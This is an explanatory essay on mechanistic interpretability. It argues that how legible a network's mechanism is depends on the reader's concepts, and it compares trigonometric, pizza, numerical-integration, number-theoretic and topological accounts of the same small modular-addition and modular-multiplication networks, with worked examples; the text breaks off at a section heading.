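# How the legibility of a neural network's mechanism depends on the concepts its reader has

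## Mechanisms, descriptions and readers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a long list of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights a trained network's mechanism, the steps by which it turns an input into an output. Researchers can read every weight exactly, but two competent people can still form opposite impressions of the same weights because one knows a piece of mathematics that the other doesn't. Interpretability researchers disagree about what follows from this. Some want explanations that people find intuitive, while others care more about how compactly and exactly an explanation describes the network, even if few people can read it.

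Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime are a small, clear example. Given two numbers, such a network must output the remainder when their product is divided by a prime such as 113. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) examined these networks with the Fourier transform, a standard tool that splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Networks trained on addition had shown a few strong waves, but the multiplication networks used all frequencies equally. Furuta and colleagues did not attempt to write out the multiplication networks' method in full.

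Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 112. The network answered every remaining pair correctly, so it can't simply have memorised answers. Nguyen then applied the Fourier transform to a table of its weights with 112 rows, one for each input number. With the rows in counting order, no frequency stood out. Without changing the network, Nguyen then put the rows in the order 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on, where each number is three times the last, modulo 113. The same transform now gave four sharp peaks. In counting order, none of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its variation at a single frequency, but 496 did in the new order.

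### Neurons, activations and logits

Nguyen's network is a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in large language models. An embedding table first turns each input number into a row of 128 numbers. A step called attention then carries this information to the position where the answer will appear, and a block of neurons processes it there.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. In this network the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0.

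Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the output of a block as H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + …, where H₁ is the activation of the first neuron and V₁ is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to it. A neuron with a high activation therefore adds a lot of its list to the running total, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

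"Feature" is harder to define. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, starts with the easy definition of a feature as a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations and that someone can put into words, such as "contains a car". Olah finds this too human-centred because it rules out any feature that people don't understand. Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a network's activations break down into, which is vaguer but doesn't require anyone to have a word for them.

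The same problem arises when counting the features of a single neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that pushes the output towards the word "John" when the text is about the Gospel writer, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the researcher counts as a single concept.

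### Reverse engineering and faithful explanations

Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the program's binary code and the activations as its memory. Someone who takes apart a compiled program has no variable names, so they must first decide how to divide the memory into variables and then work out what each one stands for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the job into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If the proposal fails the test, the researcher revises it or divides the network differently.

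Some researchers no longer aim for a full account. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the complete decomposition of networks as the historical focus of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

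An explanation can correctly predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which people might do with simple carries but a small transformer did with Fourier transforms. If someone explained that transformer as adding digits and carrying ones, the explanation would predict every output, but none of its steps would correspond to anything inside the network.

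Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two kinds of match. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the intermediate values the explanation predicts, layer by layer, closely match the network's actual activations. This report uses "faithful" from here on for the second, stricter property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the middle of three levels of description, which they take from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. Researchers can inspect a neural network's machinery directly, but they still have to work out its algorithm.

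Many papers use "faithfulness" more loosely. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) report a faithfulness of 0.96 for the parts of a language model that do arithmetic. They replaced the activations of all other parts with their averages and measured how much of the signal for the correct answer survived. Such a score shows which parts matter, but it takes further work to establish what those parts do, step by step.

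### Clean mechanisms and legible mechanisms

A mechanism is clean if it has a short, uniform description that covers nearly all inputs. Nguyen's network is clean because one rule covers all 12,544 pairs. The opposite is a bag of heuristics, in which the network adds up the outputs of many partial rules that each work for some inputs.

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic in this second way. In their running example, 226 − 68, one neuron activates strongly when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons depend on other patterns, such as whether the first number is even. Each one slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, and their combined effect is enough for the model to produce it. For each of the four operations, the researchers took the 3,200 most important neurons and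 could assign 91% of them to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. This partial drop fits the idea that many rules overlap on each problem. They also concede that they defined the rule types themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, so the 91% partly reflects their choice of categories.

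Naganna and colleagues also report that models use the same neurons whether a problem is written as symbols, Python code or a story. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

Researchers can disagree about which label fits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and they describe addition as a single algorithm. In their account, the models place each number on a helix (a line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100) and combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. When they tested this by replacing the real activations with the fitted helix, much of the effect on the answer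 remained. But they could not isolate the step that produces the helix of the sum, which is what would make this an algorithm for adding. Periodic structure alone doesn't settle which label fits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) reports on a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digit of each input number from the model's activations at the answer position, but the last digit of the sum was nearly absent.

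Legibility depends on the reader as well as the mechanism, so a claim that a mechanism is legible is incomplete unless it specifies the reader. A mechanism is legible to a reader if that reader can follow it and use it. The reader may be a layperson, a specialist or another AI system. What a reader can follow depends on their conceptual vocabulary, the concepts they can already use without an explanation.

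A current debate shows how easily legibility is confused with having a short description. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that a network's own neurons are its "legible building blocks" and estimates that about 90% of them in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. This is mostly evidence about the legibility of individual neurons, and a network made entirely of readable neurons could still have no short description. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured another property, the number of neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the two sets of measurements don't contradict each other. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose about twentyfold.

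Cleanness and legibility can combine in four ways. The reader in this table is a person without special training.

| | This reader can follow it | This reader cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean algorithm** | Adding long numbers in columns, with carries | Multiplying modulo 113 by way of discrete logarithms |
| **Many simple rules** | A spam filter that adds points for each of twenty suspicious words | Logic gates stacked into a computer |

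The logic gates fit their row only loosely, since they feed into one another instead of adding up their outputs, and the computer they form may be running a very clean program. They are there because anyone can learn what a single gate does in a minute, but knowing what every gate does gives almost no idea of what the machine is doing. A language model's arithmetic neurons raise a similar worry. A rule like "the result is between 150 and 180" is perfectly clear, but a few thousand such rules acting at once are hard to understand. If the reader is a number theorist instead, the discrete-logarithm entry moves to the left-hand column but stays in the same row.

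### The mathematics in small numbers

Addition modulo n is addition on a clock with n hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. The case n = 10 is also familiar, because a number modulo 10 is its last digit. For example, 7 + 8 is 15, which is 5 modulo 10.

A wave of frequency k on n points is the list of values cos(2πkx/n) for x = 0, 1, ..., n − 1. It goes through k full cycles over the n points. On four points, the wave of frequency 1 is 1, 0, −1, 0 and the wave of frequency 2 is 1, −1, 1, −1. Each cosine wave may have a sine partner, which is the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For frequency 1 this is 0, 1, 0, −1. The discrete Fourier transform takes any list of n numbers and computes how much of each wave it contains. For example, the list 3, 1, −1, 1 is a constant 1 plus twice the wave of frequency 1. A list is sparse in frequency if it is made of few waves and dense if it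 is made of nearly all of them. A dense list usually looks like noise.

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, each member must have an inverse that undoes it, and the placing of brackets must not affect the result. The hours of a clock form a group under addition. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a group under multiplication modulo 5, and each of them is a power of 2, since the successive powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3, which then repeat. Such a group is called cyclic, and 2 is called a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that produces it, so 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying two members therefore corresponds to adding their logarithms on a four-hour clock. For 3 × 4, the logarithms 3 and 2 add to 5, which is 1 on that clock, and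 the number with logarithm 1 is 2. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

These four numbers are enough to reproduce Nguyen's two readings on a small scale. Suppose a weight takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 for the inputs 1, 2, 4, 3. In that order, the values form a single wave. In counting order, for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, the same values become 1, 0, 0, −1. The Fourier transform of this list contains every wave available for four points, with half the cosine wave of frequency 1, half the sine wave of the same frequency and half the wave of frequency 2.

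In the real network the generator is 3 and the four main frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Write α and β for the logarithms of the two inputs and γ for that of a candidate answer. Nguyen finds that the candidate's logit is approximately a weighted sum of four terms of the form cos(2πk(α + β − γ)/112), one for each frequency k. For the right answer, α + β − γ is a multiple of 112, so every cosine equals 1 and the logit is as high as it can be. For a wrong answer, the cosines don't all equal 1 and they partly cancel. The network needs several frequencies because a single one can give different candidates the same value. For example, frequency 2 gives the same value to two candidates whose logarithms differ by 56, but frequency 47 gives them opposite values.

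Waves are not enough for every group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. The six ways of shuffling three objects also form a group, but there the order of operations matters, so swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Groups like this require representations, which assign a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proposal that networks for group tasks work in roughly this way, treating the members as linear operators and composing them.

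On a four-hour clock, each hour can stand for that many quarter turns of the plane. One quarter turn followed by two makes three, just as 1 + 2 = 3. The entries of the matrices for these rotations are, up to sign, the cosine and sine waves of frequency 1, so Fourier analysis is the special case of representation theory that applies to clocks.

The 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange three coordinates form a representation of the shuffles. Every one of them leaves a point with three equal coordinates where it is, so the representation splits into a trivial 1 × 1 part and a 2 × 2 part that describes the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. A representation that can't be split further, such as the 2 × 2 part, is called irreducible, or an irrep for short.

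Cosets can be defined without matrices. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and shifting it by each member of the whole group divides that group into blocks of equal size, called cosets. On a six-hour clock, the hours 0 and 3 form a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Knowing which coset a number is in is the same as knowing its remainder when divided by 3.

### Precision, generality and intuitiveness

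Precision is how closely a description matches the network's actual internal values and outputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a formula with five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits of a network for modular addition. Generality is how many inputs, training runs, architectures and tasks a description holds for. Nguyen's account held for ten primes between 59 and 113, but at 113 it held for only about 80% of training runs from different random starting points. Intuitiveness is how easily a reader without special training can follow and use a description. "Adds up the digits and carries" is much more intuitive than any description that uses cosines.

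Description length is the number of bits it takes to state something in a given language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a system as having structure if a description of what generates its behaviour takes fewer bits than a record of that behaviour. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. They add that compression alone doesn't make an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted replaces about 1.4 million logits with five coefficients, but the reduction is that large only in a language that already has a short way to write "cosine".

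## The same modular-addition network in five vocabularies

Addition modulo a prime has become a standard test case in interpretability research. Since 2023, researchers have described the small networks that learn it in five vocabularies: trigonometry, averages of points in a disc, numerical integration, number theory and topology. They studied a family of networks rather than a single one. The first network adds modulo 113, most later ones add modulo 59, and some have no adjustable attention. But the designs are similar enough to treat the descriptions as rivals, and in one case a team downloaded the networks an earlier team had published and described them differently.

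### Trigonometry: adding angles

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the same size as Nguyen's, on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network fitted those pairs early in training but began to answer unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking.

A reader who doesn't know trigonometry sees a table of 113 rows and 128 columns in the trained network, and 512 neurons whose activations form regular stripes when plotted against the inputs. The stripes suggest some kind of order, but the reader can't tell from them how the network could produce a sum.

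In the trigonometric account, the embedding table turns an input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p for a frequency k and a modulus p. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. The attention and neuron layers then compute the point at the angle w(a + b), using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and the network adds up these scores over its frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock, because people add angles the same way when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

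A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. For a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The table gives the score of each candidate answer c, cos(2πk(8 − c)/7), for the first two frequencies k.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
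| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours, 0 and 2, by only 0.38. The second frequency gives those neighbours low scores and gives high scores to 4 and 5, which scored lowest with k = 1, so the lead grows to 1.60. Adding k = 3, the last frequency available, would bring the right answer's score to 3 and every wrong answer's to −0.50.

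Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses five of its 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they removed any one of these from the logits, the loss (a measure of how badly the scores fit the right answers) rose significantly. When they kept only these five, the loss fell by 70%, so the network does better without the parts that a description in these five frequencies leaves out. They also fitted each neuron with a short expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The fit was good for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing their real activations with the fitted ones raised the loss by only 3%.

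This account leaves out how the network multiplies. The identity uses products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a ReLU can only set negative numbers to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that these products appear in the neurons' output, but not how the neurons compute them.

The cosines can also be an idealisation. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks without attention to add modulo 97 and found that their input weights formed square waves, almost always taking either a high or a low value. In hand-built networks with 64 ReLU neurons, square-wave input weights gave 44% accuracy and cosines gave 37%. When the neurons squared their input instead of applying a ReLU, cosines gave 96% and square waves 80%. The best shape therefore seems to depend on the type of neuron, and a reader who describes all these networks as "cosines" gets the frequencies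 and phases right but the weights wrong.

In another experiment, Swaroop gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, and the resulting networks answered 0.4% of unseen pairs correctly. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%. The idealised version captures a pattern that is in the weights, but it predicts the original networks' outputs very poorly.

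### The pizza: averaging two points

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. The second kind can only add the two points on the circle before they reach the neurons, and the average of two points on a circle generally lies inside it.

The average is still informative. In the modulus-7 example, four pairs have the answer 1: 4 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 0 and 1. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is on the circle, and that of 3 and 5 is 62% of the way out in the same direction. The other two are on the far side of the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by computing which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza,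 hence the name.

In symbols, the midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point at the angle w(a + b)/2. The angle is half of what the network needs, and a negative cosine puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because a half turn becomes a full turn. The score for a candidate c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62 at k = 1 and 0.22 at k = 2. These factors reduce the right answer's lead from 1.60 to 0.51. If the two inputs are almost opposite on one circle, the factor is close to zero and the midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network must then rely on its other circles.

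The pizza formula explains how a network can add without multiplying its inputs. It needs only absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It also explains why the logit of the right answer in the fixed-attention network depended strongly on a − b. This would puzzle a reader who knew only the clock formula, because a − b shouldn't matter if the network simply adds angles. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of that network's embedding and deleted the rest, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the resulting logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, the network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100% with the same number.

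Zhong and colleagues also wrote out the weights behind one circle in a related network with no attention. The weights form 44 expressions, beginning with 0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253, each with its own output weight. The list looks disorderly, but when x and y trace a circle as cos(t) and sin(t), the weighted total closely follows 8cos(2t + 2), a wave with twice the frequency of the input.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by computing it and looking at the result, but they did not explain why 44 untidy expressions should add up to a clean wave. Their account also covers only networks whose embeddings form circles. By their strict test, 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis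 of these networks to future work.

### Numerical integration: the area under a curve

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues set out to explain the doubling. They studied transformers with fixed attention and 512 neurons, again on addition modulo 59.

They found that almost every neuron has one main frequency and its own phase φ, which is how far its wave is shifted. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is proportional to cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). The first cosine is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so it can be factored out. After the ReLU, the neuron adds to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase.

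A reader without calculus sees a long sum of clipped waves, with no reason to expect a simple total. A reader who knows calculus can recognise a quadrature scheme, a way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value, where φ runs from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

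The ReLU is zero over half of the range, so only the other half contributes to the integral. On that half, the product of two cosines is half the sum of a wave in φ and a wave in 3φ. Integrating the first gives cos(w(a + b − c)), and integrating the second subtracts a third of that. The result is proportional to the clock's score, and multiplying it by the common factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza's. A negative value of cos(w(a − b)/2) makes no difference, because it shifts φ by half a turn and the doubled phase by a full turn.

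The evidence for phase doubling is strong. In the main model, a line with output phase equal to twice input phase fits the neurons at frequency 12 with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The evidence that the rectangles are evenly spaced is weaker. The gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, and if the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would about equal their average. The spacing is therefore hardly more regular than chance, although enough scattered points can still estimate an area well.

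Yip and colleagues trained another 150 transformers to see how general this is. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Of those 100 models, 78 showed phase doubling with an R² above 0.9 at all their main frequencies, and in 54 the average gap exceeded the gaps' standard deviation.

The integral also gives a way to check the neurons with less computation than running all 3,481 pairs of inputs through them. The curve under the rectangles is never steeper than 2, whatever the values of a, b and c, so the width of a rectangle limits how far its flat top can be from the curve. Adding up these limits takes a single pass over the neurons and bounds the error for all inputs at once, which is the idea behind compact proofs. For the four frequencies of the main model, Yip and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 48% to 70% of the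 integral's typical size. The real errors, which they found by brute force, were 3% to 5%. A guarantee below 100% shows that the integral does better than predicting zero every time, which would give an error of 100%. But the guarantee is more than ten times looser than the real errors, and it covers the main calculation inside the neurons without proving that the network's answers are right.

Yip and colleagues also found that the main model's logits, which should have followed the pizza formula, fitted the clock formula better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They explained this by splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The contribution of the absolute-value half fits the pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. The difference comes from a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which helps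 the right answer most when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, where the pizza method is weakest. For 3 and 5 at k = 2 in the modulus-7 example, the pizza factor is only 0.22, but −cos(w(a − b)) is 0.90.

A good fit to a formula can point to the wrong mechanism. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), clock-type terms explained 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the pizza formula, and pizza-type terms explained the same share for artificial clock logits. A better test is to add the pizza terms to a fit that already has the clock terms. This raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza logits, but by at most 0.12 points for the networks trained in that study.

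Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between their two designs, using a coefficient α, which they call the attention rate, to set the share of ordinary attention that the network keeps. A network with α = 1 is a normal transformer, which tends to learn the clock, while one with α = 0 has fixed attention and tends to learn the pizza. Yip and colleagues reverse these values when they describe the earlier work, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers together. This doesn't affect their results, because they specify directly that attention is fixed.

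*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled phase, which it credits to earlier papers, in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. It describes the sum over neurons as a majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy score, but the phases are spread so symmetrically around the circle that the noise cancels. A majority vote is much easier to follow than an integral and describes the same kind of sum, but readers still need the formulas to work out how much noise remains.

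### Number theory: approximate remainders

The networks described so far use different frequencies. Nanda's uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, Zhong's pizza network uses 3, 17 and 44, and Yip's uses 12, 18, 21 and 22. To a reader who knows trigonometry but no number theory, these lists look arbitrary, and the clock and the pizza look like separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, describes them all with one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

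The original theorem describes how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets.

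McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on a reordered circle. For frequency 2 and modulus 7, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Each step adds 4 modulo 7, because 2 × 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. In this order, the wave of frequency 2 becomes a single smooth cycle, much as Nguyen's reordering made the multiplication network easier to read. A wave that peaks at 1 is positive only at 1 and its two neighbours, 4 and 5.

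The table of scores for 3 + 5 shows the whole method. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 has a positive score at both frequencies.

Unlike the earlier accounts, this one explains how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. By their formula, for instance, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer will score more than 0.4 above every wrong one, when each frequency contributes at most 1. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 only doubles the required number to eight. The exact choice of frequencies hardly matters, which is why the lists of frequencies look arbitrary. When they trained networks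 on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

The template also covers deeper networks, which the earlier accounts mostly omitted. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers. In those without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer with simple sums of waves and keep 100% accuracy under a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b. For a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

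Some of this generality, though, comes from the loose definition of an approximate coset, which can be a run of any length. Any wave that passes through a ReLU is positive on some run of neighbours, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The testable claims are that neurons are sinusoidal and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly.

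The account deliberately leaves out how the weights carry out each step, so a reader who has only this description couldn't predict that a pizza network does poorly on opposite inputs. Networks with one layer of neurons and no learned embedding use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding an embedding or a second layer cuts this to a handful, for reasons that the account doesn't explain and McCracken and colleagues don't know.

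### Topology: from a torus to a circle

An input to one of these networks is a pair of numbers, each represented by a point on a circle. All pairs of points on two circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The answers lie on a single circle, so modular addition is a map from a torus to a circle, which a network can compute in stages. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the supposedly different mechanisms are different ways of splitting this map into stages.

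When all the neurons of one frequency are considered together, each pair of inputs is a point whose coordinates are those neurons' values before the ReLU. A network that adds modulo 59 therefore gives a cloud of 3,481 points in a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. Someone reading the neurons one at a time would not see the cloud's shape.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the cloud can have only two shapes if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and the phases of the two waves follow the same distribution. The cloud is a flat disc, the same one that the pizza method uses, if the phases are always equal, and a torus if they are independent. The disc is a torus flattened by adding its coordinates in pairs. The clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, would have to produce a circle at this stage, which the theorem rules out.

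To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both clouds were discs, with more than 99% of their variation in two directions. A torus did appear in a design without attention that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. They then compared designs across 703 trained networks (703 of each design, according to an appendix) by recording which pair of inputs activates each neuron most strongly. The statistical distance between ordinary and fixed attention was only about 0.02. They conclude that Zhong's clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

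In multilayer networks, counting the holes in each cloud distinguishes a disc, which has none, from a circle, which has one. By this count, designs that add the embeddings usually began with a disc and reached a circle in later layers. The count adds an explanation of what the networks have in common from layer to layer, even if their weights look very different. But shape alone doesn't give the size of an error or show how a ReLU turns a disc into a circle, and the method so far applies only to modular addition.

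### One algorithm or several?

Most of the five descriptions are compatible. The integral explains a step that the trigonometric and pizza accounts assumed, and the approximate cosets are the positive parts of the same cosines. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections one level at a time. Two programs can implement breadth-first search with different data structures and very different machine code. On this view, clock and pizza are likewise two implementations of one algorithm.

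The clock and pizza accounts share a template, but they still make different predictions at a finer level of detail. If the pizza account is right, a network with only one of its circles left should fail for inputs that are nearly opposite each other, and if the clock account is right it shouldn't. Zhong and colleagues saw this failure in the network with fixed attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. They also measured how similarly the two inputs affect the logits, on a scale where 100% means identically. The network with fixed attention scored 99% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33%.

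The discs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found don't explain them either, since both kinds of network have a disc before the ReLU. The discs do count against Zhong's version of the clock, in which attention has already multiplied the inputs by the time they reach the neurons. Nanda and colleagues claimed more loosely that attention and the neurons together compute the products, and they fitted most of their formulas to values after the ReLU. A network can have both a disc before the ReLU and products after it. The evidence therefore favours one general algorithm, which these accounts describe at several levels of detail. They really disagree about only one step, which is how a transformer with ordinary attention gets from two separate angles to their sum.

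## The view that legibility is a relation between a mechanism and a reader

People have seen stripes, a clock, a way of estimating areas or a set of approximate remainders in a modular-addition network, depending on the reader's training. One response is that legibility depends on the reader as well as the network, just as whether a shelf is within reach depends on the person reaching as well as the shelf's height.

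Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a version of this view. They want explanations that are accurate, compressed and understandable to people, and they argue that the best such explanation is both theory-laden, because it depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with, and value-laden, because it depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. Similarly, among the accounts of modular addition, the one based on approximate remainders is best for working out how many frequencies a larger network will need, and the pizza account is best for predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong.

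Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one must also choose how to measure precision. Swaroop's networks trained on partly wrong labels show why the measure matters. Ideal waves were a precise description of the frequencies and phases in those networks' weights but a terrible description of the networks' outputs.

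Researchers also bring concepts to methods that seem to rely only on the data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as sums of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item stands for one concept. The researcher doesn't choose the items, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the method assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. These assumptions don't suit every mechanism. For example, a number represented as a point on a circle has two coordinates, both usually active, so a method that looks for sparse items might cut the circle into arcs.

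Some explanations are still better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one. In their view, the reader's concepts and purposes then determine which faithful explanation is best. I don't think faithfulness is quite so separate from the reader, because how closely two explanations match depends on the measure used, and they have just argued that the choice of measure depends on the reader's purposes.

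### Opacity and intelligibility in the philosophy of science

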